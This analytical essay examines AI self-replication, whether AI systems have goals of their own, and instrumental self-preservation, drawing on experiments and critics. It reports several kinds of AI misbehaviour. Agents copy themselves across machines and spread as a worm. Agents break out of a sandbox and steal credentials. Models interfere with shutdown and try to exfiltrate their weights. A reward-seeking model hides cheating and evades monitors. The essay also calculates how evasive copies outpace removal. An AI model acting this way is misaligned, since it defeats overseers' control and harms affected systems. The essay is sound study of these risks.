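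Some of the copies copied themselves in turn. In the laboratory, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs in the first round, 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third, again without refusals. Each later round used a different target and started from a copy that had worked. At 6 percent, an agent needs about 17 attempts on average to make one new copy. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and did not intervene after that.

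All of these copies needed the kind of powerful chips found in data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether cheap household devices might be enough. In one test at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The split model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply would take about 13 minutes.

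The test closest to replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers planted an AI "worm", a program that copies itself from computer to computer, on one machine and instructed it to find the others and set up a working model on each. Controlled by GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

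### What the critics object to

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He has a good case on the first two. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the imitation devices required no login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, the model directing the copying, which ran on a separate server. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It therefore spread another model rather than itself, and switching off its server would have stopped the spread.

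Zhou and Freeman acknowledged much of this. They called the result an upper bound on real-world success, and *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objection about agency, that the researchers' software launched the programs and told them to spread, is weaker. It would be a serious objection to a test of what AI systems are inclined to do, but this study tested what they are able to do.

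Critics made similar points about Palisade's study. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues acknowledge that each target had a single, easily exploited flaw and none of a real company's defences. They also told the agents which computer to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find computers that are reachable, badly protected and powerful enough to run it, which the researchers think is probably the main obstacle.

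The size of the weights is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving so much data through a monitored network would look suspicious. It probably would in an ordinary office, but companies that work with AI routinely make such large transfers. The objection also becomes weaker as small models improve. Palisade's results show how quickly that can happen, since Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size.

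An agent might also spread without copying any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that copy only what makes them distinctive, such as their instructions and memories, and run on a model already available elsewhere. These files are far smaller than the weights. But an agent that relies on a company's model can run only as long as the company serves it, so the company could stop the agent by cutting off access. This would not work if the agent ran on stolen or downloaded weights.

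The critics are right that none of these experiments shows an AI system spreading across the real internet. Weak hardware would also limit what such a system could do. 量子位 reports a calculation based on Kimwolf, ordinary malware that infected more than two million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. A network of that size would be very hard to switch off and could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model, but their combined output would only be roughly that of 40 leading data-centre chips.

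Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-replication a smaller part in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category that does not delay a model's release. These changes are odd, because the measured ability of AI systems to replicate was rising fast at the time.

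### Copying without instruction

In all the experiments described so far, somebody told the agent to copy a model. Air and colleagues distinguish this ability from propensity, meaning whether a system would try to copy itself without being told, and review other researchers' findings on propensity. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and over half tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

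AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The findings are consistent if current models rarely copy themselves without a reason but sometimes do so when the situation gives them one. For example, an agent that has to keep an overloaded service running may start more copies of itself to handle the load.

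Feral AI could also begin with a human prompt. In Palisade's demonstration across three continents, each agent passed the original instruction to replicate on to the copy it had made, and that copy then followed it. One person could therefore start the process and lose control of it, even while every copy was still doing what that person had asked.

### Staying in operation

Reproductive autonomy requires a system to maintain its copies as well as make them, because computers break down, owners wipe them, and somebody has to pay for rented ones. Palisade stopped its demonstration after the third new copy, so the demonstration could not show how long the copies would have lasted.

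To study this problem directly, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, released six agents on the internet with no assigned task and followed them for about twelve weeks. Every call to an agent's language model used up some of its fixed monthly budget, and the researchers treated running out as death. The agents had lasting memories and could rewrite the files that described their character and policies.

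The agents struggled to earn money. Their mass posting drew little response, and one person dismissed it as "slop". Websites blocked their attempts to earn money, and logins failed while their budgets fell. The agents began writing less and trying to build relationships, and the project did record the first income an agent had earned from outside. One agent, called sami, ran into trouble early on because the software woke it every five minutes, day and night, which used up most of its daily budget. The researchers solved this by lengthening the interval.

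People gave the agents a great deal of other help, including creating accounts, repairing failures and making changes the agents asked for. This was partly because an agent cannot get an identity or a digital wallet on its own. RepliBench found matching weaknesses a year earlier, in passing identity checks and setting up lasting deployments. Someone who wanted to release a self-copying agent could supply the accounts in advance, but a growing population of agents would need more accounts or would have to run on stolen computing power.

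OpenLife is also poor evidence that AI systems want to survive. Masumori and colleagues built the agents on a platform whose defaults included a clause against self-preservation and a description of the agent as an assistant. They removed or reversed these defaults to see what agents organised around their own persistence would do. They present the work as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. They also set up all six agents themselves, so the work tests whether agents can maintain themselves but not whether they can reproduce.

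### Why copying is not yet evolution

Selection requires heritable variation as well as differences in reproductive success. Suppose a thousand identical copies of an AI system are running on a thousand computers, and half of the owners notice and delete theirs. The remaining copies survived by luck and are no better at hiding than the deleted ones. Because there is no heritable variation among them, the copies they go on to make will be no better at hiding either.

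The tiny models in Hintze's experiments avoid this problem because they make mistakes when they write out the program that trains their successors. Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. In each sample, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and the errors in all the others were fatal. One fatal error was a single garbled file name, which meant the new model was saved where it would not be found.

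Hintze tested whether offspring can inherit a nonlethal mistake by adding about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer copies but never runs. One viable mutant had "evs." in place of the word "ever". All 20 of its offspring carried the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. This shows inheritance but not adaptation, because an error in a comment has no effect.

Larger models are much harder to reproduce in this way. Hintze compares several methods.

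| Method | What can vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | Nothing | Cheap, but cannot evolve |
| Write a program that trains the offspring | The program | Evolves in tiny models |
| Copy the weights with mutations | The weights | In tiny models, the line collapses, stops changing, or adapts a little and stalls |
| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | In a small commercial-type model, passes on only some knowledge and takes days of computing |
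| Copy the weights and train the copy further | The training text | Not tested |

Several leading models could write a self-replicating program for a tiny model when Hintze asked them to. But it is currently technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. The untested method, further training of an existing model, deserves more attention than it has received. Human developers do this routinely, it is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, and the resulting changes to the weights would pass to later copies.

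AI systems can also improve from one generation to the next without changing their weights, which is easier. In another of Anthropic's tests, each agent tried to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware and then left notes for its successor. According to 量子位, the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones, with the same 9-billion-weight model used for all six generations. Access to a much stronger model as an adviser did not help, apparently because the small model could not form useful questions.

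This was learning, not selection, because each agent built on earlier agents' notes and no rival lines competed. But the notes were heritable and affected success. If many lines with different notes were spreading at once, those with better notes would set up more copies, and selection could act on the notes. The whole agent could therefore evolve even if its weight file were copied exactly. Nobody has yet run the experiment with competing lines.

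### Growth against removal

Whether escaped copies could evolve affects how hard they would be to get rid of. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on household devices would spread slowly, taking days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would become about a million in 60 days, after 20 doublings, provided that nothing stopped it and it did not run out of devices.

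When each copy turns into *k* copies in a round, defenders have to remove more than a fraction 1 − 1 ÷ *k* of them to shrink the population. With *k* = 1.26, that is about 20.6 percent a day. If defenders remove 20 percent a day, the population still grows by just under 1 percent a day. If they remove 25 percent, it halves about every 12 days, and a million copies take around eight months to disappear.

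The threshold is 20.6 percent a day because removing copies at that rate eliminates half of them in three days, the time the rest need to double. So the population shrinks if defenders find and delete the typical copy in less than three days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half the copies every 10 days, the population would still double every 4.3 days. AI worms might be easier to notice than ordinary intruders because of the traffic they cause, but few people monitor their television boxes.

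A faster replicator would be harder to contain. If the number of copies doubled every day, defenders would need to remove half of them daily to keep the number from growing, compared with about 9 percent daily if it doubled every week. Measures that slow the spread, such as better passwords on household devices, therefore reduce the share of copies that defenders must remove.

If the copies are all identical, removing 25 percent of them a day is enough to keep the total falling. Heritable differences change this. Suppose one copy in a hundred has a trait that helps it escape notice, so defenders remove only 15 percent of such copies a day while still removing 25 percent of the others. The total falls for five weeks, to about a quarter of its original size, and then starts to rise because by then nearly half of the remaining copies are evasive.

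The threshold for the evasive copies is still 21 percent a day if they spread as fast as the rest, but they may spread more slowly. A copy that avoids attention by sending less data, for instance, will probably take longer to reproduce. If its doubling time rises from three days to four, defenders need to remove only 16 percent a day, and the 15 percent they remove is almost enough.

The same problem could arise even if the copies did not evolve on their own. A criminal could release identical copies, see which ones defenders caught, and then release an improved version, as makers of ordinary malware do. Defenders would then face a population that kept adapting because a person was still changing the program.

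## Whether a selected behaviour is a goal of the system's own

An escaped program that spread because defenders kept overlooking it would seem to want to survive. It is harder to settle whether it would actually want anything, partly because people use "goal" to mean at least four different things.

The *function* of a trait is the effect that led selection to favour it. For example, polar bears evolved white fur because it hides them from seals, though no bear intended this. An *assigned task* is something a person has told a system to do. An *attributed goal* is one that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so helps predict its behaviour. A *guiding aim* is an internal state that represents an outcome and steers the system towards it in many different situations. An AI system has a goal of its own if it has a guiding aim that no developer or user gave it.

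The table applies these ideas to five cases. For the machines, the function column uses the designer's choices in place of natural selection.

| | Function | Assigned task | Does attributing a goal help? | Guiding aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Infecting cells and making more viruses | None | Hardly | None |
| Thermostat | Keeping a room warm | The temperature on the dial | A little, but the wiring explains everything | A set point that controls one switch |
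| Chess program | Playing well | Winning the current game | Yes, often more than studying the code does | A way of scoring positions, useless outside chess |
| Dog | Surviving and breeding, and pleasing breeders | Whatever its owner commands | Yes | Very probably, for food, safety and company |
| Language model agent | Doing what developers trained and chose it for | The user's request | Yes, within a task | Disputed |

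An agent might behave exactly as if it had an aim even though no single state inside it represents one, so evidence for an attributed goal is not necessarily evidence for a guiding aim. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine a model's internal representations separately from its dispositions to act.

### Why selection need not produce a wish to reproduce

Selection keeps the variants that leave more copies, whether or not they represent copying as an outcome. Human sexual desire, for example, evolved because it led to children, but people who use contraception satisfy the desire while preventing the children, and they are not mistaken about their own goal. Reproduction was the function of the desire, but people who feel it need not want to reproduce.

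In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) would not necessarily expect a language model to think about reducing its training loss, the measure of error that training drives down. They compare the model to animals, which do not think about genetic fitness even though one could describe every animal as trying to maximise it.

Evolution works through proxies because an animal cannot wait to find out whether a berry will kill it. A bitter taste makes the animal spit the berry out before it is poisoned. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls such stand-ins for natural selection "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. They sometimes fail, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but Heylighen adds that natural selection eliminates organisms that make such mistakes systematically.

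Selection can take a long time to spread a desire for reproduction itself. Suppose one person in a hundred has a heritable desire for children as such, and that where contraception is available these people have 10 percent more children than everyone else. The desire would need about 49 generations to reach half the population, which at 25 years each is more than 1,200 years. If a firm revised its prompts every week, a trait with the same advantage would become as common in less than a year. AI systems could therefore come closer to wanting reproduction itself than humans have, if variants with that aim arose and the aim led to more copies.

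Selection is more likely to produce a proxy that nobody predicted. In Pilgrim's token market, agents survived by making a profit, but the prompts that spread were about keeping quiet. An agent with one of those prompts would presumably stay just as quiet and go bankrupt in a market that penalised wrong answers.

Proxies are hard to predict because many proxies produce the same behaviour until conditions change. Suppose firms keep the agents whose customers give the highest ratings. A successful agent might aim to solve customers' problems, get high ratings, avoid arguments or stay in use. As long as good work is the only way to get high ratings, all four aims produce good work, so selection does not favour one over another. The aims lead to different behaviour once the agent finds that it can edit the ratings.

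A general aim of surviving has an advantage over simple habits only when threats are too varied for habits to cover and the system can recognise new ones. If firms delete agents for one known reason, such as going over budget, the agents need only a habit of staying within budget. Feral agents that faced many kinds of removal would be more likely to have a general aim of surviving. But the agent that edits its ratings is already a problem, even if it doesn't mind being switched off.

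### The case that AI systems want nothing

Boudry thinks the word "goal" has misled people about AI. In his view, evolved creatures have bundles of drives that stay the same across contexts and belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to preserve itself, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. He writes that a language model will never do anything if nobody prompts it.

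This contrast combines four separate differences: where a goal came from, how broad it is, how long it lasts and whether it includes self-preservation. A system could have any mixture of these. For example, a person could give an agent the broad, lasting goal of making a company as large as possible. The picture of a model that sits idle until it is asked a question also fits chatbots better than agents, which can run on a timer, as sami did in OpenLife.

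Boudry allows that even genes have "interests", because how common a gene becomes depends on what it does. A moth with deceptive wing markings understands nothing, but the genes for the markings spread when the markings fool predators. He argues that a deployed language model's future spread, by contrast, does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is true if its developer never learns of the conversation, but not if flattery persuades users to keep a chatbot and the developer builds the next version from the most popular chatbots. By Boudry's own standard, the habit of flattery would then have interests, even though people did all the copying.

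The engineer Eric Drexler (2025) makes a more detailed case in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* by comparing what selection acts on in nature and in machine learning. In nature it acts on whole organisms, and those that die leave no further offspring, so all of an animal's abilities evolved under pressure to survive. In machine learning, developers keep the weights that reduce errors on training tasks, the network designs that learn efficiently and the training methods that reliably produce useful systems. None of these choices rewards a system for staying in existence. Drexler argues that training by trial and error doesn't either, because a program can learn to win a game without learning to want to play it often, or even to play it at all.

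Drexler also doubts that there is always a single entity that could have the goals. A modern AI product may combine dozens of models for one job and then separate them. Copies of a system can share what each has learned, so knowledge can last even when no individual copy does. He thinks people could run even enormous projects this way. Some models would draft plans, people would choose among the plans, and other models would carry out limited tasks or check the results.

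Drexler's conclusion is more modest than his title, because he accepts that AI systems can behave as if they wanted to survive. They learn from text by people who valued their lives, and some training methods, designs and economic pressures could also produce this behaviour. He calls it "contingent agency" because it comes from particular conditions that people can change, whereas in an animal survival and reproduction organise everything.

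The argument about what developers reward does not cover by-products. A tendency to persist could spread, as wrong answers did in the token market, if it accompanied something developers reward, such as finishing long tasks. Drexler's point about temporary teams of models also needs a qualification, because a group can keep its aims while its members change. A company can pursue the same business for a century after its founders die, and a shared memory file or a standing instruction could carry a team's aim from one job to the next. If the team leaves nothing of that kind behind, Drexler is right that there is nothing to preserve.

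Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, has a stricter requirement. He holds that only organisms set their own goals, because only organisms make themselves. A living cell produces the proteins and fats that build its membrane and maintain the conditions inside it, and those conditions allow new proteins to fold into working shapes. The cell's primary goal is to keep this process going, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is therefore acting on its own behalf, even though it has no thoughts or intentions. Jaeger grants that a self-driving car has a purpose and some autonomy, but its purpose came from people. He thinks algorithms will always get their purposes from people, however large they become, and that if anyone ever creates a machine with truly general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

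Heylighen agrees that AI systems have only "acquired preferences". He writes that if the power supply to a data centre failed, the AI would do nothing to restore it, because keeping the machines running is the staff's job. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but OpenLife's agents, whose designers had organised them around persistence, wrote less as their budgets fell. Although the aim was not the agents' own, a system can evidently act to keep itself going without manufacturing its own parts.

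Jaeger's distinction between organisms and algorithms is a poor guide to what is dangerous, though it may matter a great deal for deciding what is alive. A virus cannot make anything without a host cell's machinery, so by his standard it has no goals. It can still evolve and kill people, as Boudry acknowledges.

### Attributing goals to predict behaviour

Another approach judges talk of goals by how well it predicts behaviour. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One could trace the electricity through its circuits, which would work in principle but take far too much labour. One could follow its program step by step, though the best programs were already too complex for this in 1971. Or one could assume that the computer has the goal of winning and certain information about the board, and work out the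 most reasonable move. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He thought that doubts about whether the computer *really* has desires were misplaced, because the prediction is the same whatever one calls the goal and information ascribed to it.

A critic might reply that one could say the same of a thermostat, which closes a switch because it "wants" the room at 65 degrees and "believes" that closing the switch will warm it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a way to distinguish animals from thermostats. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These behaviours are unlikely to share a physiological feature that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour, so probably only the goal unites them. A thermostat does one thing for one reason, which its wiring diagram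 already shows, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the explanation.

The intentional stance works best when the observer already has some idea of what a system is after. Dennett imagined visiting a planet full of unfamiliar creatures. If natural selection had shaped them, a visitor could assume that they sought what they needed to survive, and infer their beliefs from that. Smith and colleagues point out that observers can't start from the same assumption with language models. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's motives, so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Sceptics cite the lack of an evolutionary past as a reason to think that AI systems have no goals, but it also suggests that any goals they did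 have would be hard to identify.

The two approaches conflicted in an exchange about Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to slow AI development. Séb Krier, who works at Google, objected that very capable AI need not arrive "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group asked how else people were supposed to talk about AI behaviour. It wrote that staff at the leading companies routinely speak of AI systems' motivations because taking the intentional stance is useful and predictive. It added that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals.

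Boudry is probably right that the remark about many AIs misses Krier's point. A "unitary" system is one whose drives are coherent enough for people to treat it as a single agent, and there could be millions of such systems. The appeal to usefulness is stronger, but it proves less than the group needs. Smith and colleagues give a typical example of the stance, in which a programmer realises that Gemini *thinks* a project uses one software tool when it uses another, and corrects the prompt. Attributing this belief to Gemini is helpful, but one sentence can change the belief. Such successes, however many there are, don't show whether the model has a drive that lasts from one task to the next.

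The stance can also mislead people. *AI and World Models* (2026) warns that users instinctively attribute desires, feelings and even consciousness to language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that the models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Dennett's method can handle many of these errors, because an attribution that yields bad predictions fails by the method's own standard. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot misses her between conversations will expect behaviour that doesn't occur.

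### When it matters whose goal it is

People who worry about AI reply to the sceptics more simply that harm depends on what a system does. Agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a reader's comment on Boudry's essay, the agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and stolen credentials. Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* blames negligence by the people who ran the test. The agents were working on a benchmark that people had set them, but that did not make the attack less harmful to Hugging Face.

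Knowing whether a goal is the system's own helps to predict what the system will do next. An agent with only an assigned task should stop when the task is finished or the user cancels it, whereas an agent with a goal of its own may continue.

When two sides expect the same behaviour from a system, their dispute over whether it has goals of its own is only about words. Suppose an agent hides a failed software test from its user. Boudry would call this the mere appearance of deception, because the agent isn't acting out of self-interest, and others would call it deception, but both sides may expect the agent to do it again in similar conditions. Much of the argument over whether bacteria have goals and chess programs lack them is also about words.

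The two sides can disagree less than they seem to, even about language models. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" for a kind of behaviour that long tasks require. In the discussion of that post, one defender of the idea agreed that language models don't seem to have preferences that are coherent over time, unless a prompt or the surrounding software is meant to supply them.

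The two sides make different predictions about whether the behaviour persists across contexts. A sceptic published by HumanProgress argues that models which resist shutdown in one test comply perfectly in another when the wording and framing change, and that this looks like role-play. An agent that really aimed to keep running should pursue that outcome by different means in different settings, as Bennett's animal does with food. It should also accept worse results on its assigned task to keep running, and continue trying after the task is over.

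Behaviour that varies with the wording is evidence against such an aim, but it is not conclusive. People run out of a building they believe is on fire and stay in one they believe is safe, though their wish to live is the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues explain that this is a particular problem with language models because a new prompt may change what a model treats as true or lead it to play a different character. Researchers therefore struggle to vary one thing at a time. Agents may provide better evidence than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

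Consistent behaviour can also mislead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to evade the monitor or might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording, and the summaries would look the same in either case.

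A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, raises a similar question. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could run a similar test on the loan model by telling it that the monitor now penalises harsh wording too. If the model was planning, it should immediately look for another way round the monitor, whereas if it had only a habit, it should keep using harsh wording until further training removed the habit.

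The same kind of test would work on systems that have been through selection. Researchers could breed agents under one threat, then expose them to another. Something like this happened in Avida when Ofria varied the inputs that made programs halt during his test. The existing programs did not switch to another way of escaping deletion. New evasions had to evolve, as one would expect if the old one was only a habit.

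## Self-preservation and competition for resources without evolution

The programs in Avida needed many generations to find a way past each new version of Ofria's test. An agent that can plan might find one in minutes, and it could have a reason to look without having evolved. If it has a task to finish and someone is about to switch it off, staying on will help it finish.

### Why very different goals call for the same means

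The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that pursues almost any goal efficiently will try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to do these things. According to Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Omohundro started from microeconomics rather than from guesses about machine psychology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that we can infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence. So even a highly intelligent system that cares only about winning a game of chess has a reason to stay on until the game ends.

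The argument needs three premises. The system must have a goal that stays the same long enough to be worth protecting. It must plan far enough ahead to predict that a shutdown would come before it achieved the goal, and that it could act to prevent this. And it must have no constraint, such as a commitment to obey shutdown orders, that outweighs the benefit of staying on. An ordinary chess program does not meet the second premise. It looks many moves ahead, but it considers only moves on the board, not the possibility of being shut down.

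A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. Let *V* be the value the system places on finishing its task. Let *p* be the chance that the task gets finished if the system resists shutdown, and *q* the chance if it does not. Let *c* be the weight the system gives to everything that counts against resisting. Then resisting comes out ahead when

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*

Suppose an AI system assigns 100 points to finishing a task, and has a 60 percent chance of finishing if it resists shutdown and no chance if it accepts. It will resist unless obedience is worth at least 60 points to it. If a replacement would have a 55 percent chance of finishing the same task, obedience needs to be worth only 5 points. The system's goal is to get the task done, and its own survival matters only as a means to that. Money and computing power are also means, worth acquiring as long as they make success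 more likely.

How much this tells us about real systems depends on what "almost any goal" means. One way to defend the thesis is to count possible goals. Suppose the world could end up in ten states, and a system can bring about nine of them only if it stays on. If we pick its goal at random, with each state equally likely to be its favourite, nine goals in ten give it a reason to stay on.

A serious objection is that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. Nearly every possible string of computer code would fail to run, but we don't expect the software in a shop to fail, because programmers don't choose strings at random. Developers likewise try to train systems that stop when people tell them to. We therefore can't work out how likely an actual system is to resist shutdown by counting possible goals.

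The objection defeats the counting argument, but the thesis has a better defence. People use AI systems to get work done, and a system that is off does no work. Goals such as managing a shop, finishing a report or winning a lawsuit all give a system a reason to keep running, though nobody chose them at random. Developers have to add a willingness to stop and make it strong enough to override the task whenever the two conflict. Chin cites work by Orseau and Armstrong on "safely interruptible" agents, which would be indifferent to interruption. In the formula, such an agent would treat *p* − *q* as zero.

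This defence shows that ordinary tasks can give an agent a reason to resist, but not that the reason is strong. An agent asked to translate a page by noon has very little to protect, much less than one with a broad goal and no end date.

### Human text and reward in training

An AI system might protect itself without reasoning in this way. As Drexler noted, language models learn from text written by people who valued their lives. A model that continues such text well may produce the words and actions of someone trying to survive, whether or not survival would help with its task. Natural selection would then partly explain the behavior, but it would have acted on the writers' ancestors, not on the AI.

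Reward in training could have a similar effect. When developers train a model on mathematics and programming problems, they often reward it mainly for the right final answer. The model may learn to get past anything that keeps it from the answer, including an instruction or a shutdown. Chin points out that the same persistence makes agents useful, since an agent that gave up at every setback could not complete a long project. This persistence becomes a problem when the agent treats a person's correction as a setback to overcome.

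These sources can work together. A model may learn to reason about means and ends from human text, and training may then reward it for acting on that reasoning. But the explanations differ on what would change the behaviour.

| Explanation | What a controlled comparison should show |
|---|---|
| Selection among AI systems | Versions that survived selection protect themselves more than versions from a neutral condition |
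| Instrumental reasoning | The behaviour fades when staying on no longer helps the task |
| Imitation of human text | The behaviour changes with the story or wording, even when the consequences are the same |
| Reward for getting past obstacles | The same behaviour appears with obstacles that do not threaten the system |
| Ambiguous instructions | The behaviour fades when people say clearly what takes priority |

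In the tests below, no variants competed to leave copies, so selection during the tests cannot explain the results. Selection could still have acted earlier, when developers chose which trial versions of a model to build on. A developer could check this by giving the same tests to the versions it discarded. If the versions it kept resisted shutdown more often, its choices might have accidentally favoured resistance.

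### Agents in a world of scarce energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy and staying still used one. An agent gained 50 units when it reached an energy source and died when its energy ran out. It could also share energy, attack another agent and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

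When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an "intrinsic" drive to reproduce. However, the prompt listed reproduction as one of a few possible actions, and each agent's status report named its descendants. This wording could easily have implied that reproducing was part of the game. Giving the action a meaningless name and leaving out the descendants would show how much the wording contributed.

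The scarcity test placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. The researchers ran it with the ordinary prompt and again with an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, ordinary prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
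| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. Aggression depends more on the particular model than on its size. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

They also suggest that GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" condition points to a genuine survival instinct. Imitation explains the result at least as well. The sentence added in that condition changed neither the energy supply nor the consequences of an attack, so an agent concerned only with surviving under these rules had no reason to behave differently. An agent also gained very little by attacking, because 20 more units would keep it alive for at most 20 more steps in a world with no food.

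The study's evidence is limited. Every rate it reports is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and in one of six with the other. A difference at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time even if the prompts had no effect.

In another test, the researchers did give agents a task, which was to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models set out for the treasure in every trial, and GPT-4o-mini did so in half. The researchers then put a poison zone in the way and warned the agents that stepping on it would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83 percent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Average compliance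 across the eight models fell from 94 to 65 percent.

An agent that turned back may have been protecting itself, or it may have reasoned that it could not collect the treasure if it died. Even the models that always complied advanced fewer than seven squares on average when the route was poisoned, compared with 13 or 14 when it was safe, so crossing may not have achieved much. The instructions were also unclear about whether the user wanted the treasure even if the agent died. A better test would make the poison fatal only after the agent had handed over the treasure, with instructions specifying that the user accepted this. An agent that cared only about the task would then go, while one imitating a person who wanted to live might still refuse.

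### The shutdown tests of 2025

Palisade Research ran a test closer to a real shutdown. It gave models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would start a program to shut them down. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 interfered with that program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models nearly always let the shutdown go ahead.

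The drop from 79 to 7 suggests that unclear instructions explain much of o3's behaviour. Without the extra sentence, o3 had an order to solve problems but none to accept shutdown, so it may have wrongly put the problems first. Instrumental reasoning would also produce a drop, because an explicit order gives the model a stronger reason not to resist. But unclear instructions cannot explain everything, because in October 2025 Palisade told models that complying with the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time.

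Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. This could reflect a wish to survive, since temporary and permanent shutdown both interrupt the model's work on the problems. But a model might also reason that it could finish the problems after a temporary shutdown. Researchers could remove this possibility by promising that another model would solve the remaining problems. Any extra resistance to permanent shutdown would then be hard to explain as concern for the task.

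Palisade suggested that reward in training might be partly responsible for the interference. Researchers could check this by replacing the shutdown program with one that only blocks access to the next problem. If models interfered with both programs equally often, they would probably have learned to remove obstacles in general.

A later experiment at Anthropic gives the reward explanation some support. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report. The model then cheated more often when there was a grader, and when researchers said they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. It still looked well behaved when nothing suggested a reward or a grader. Training can therefore teach a model to work against oversight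 without giving it any interest in its own survival.

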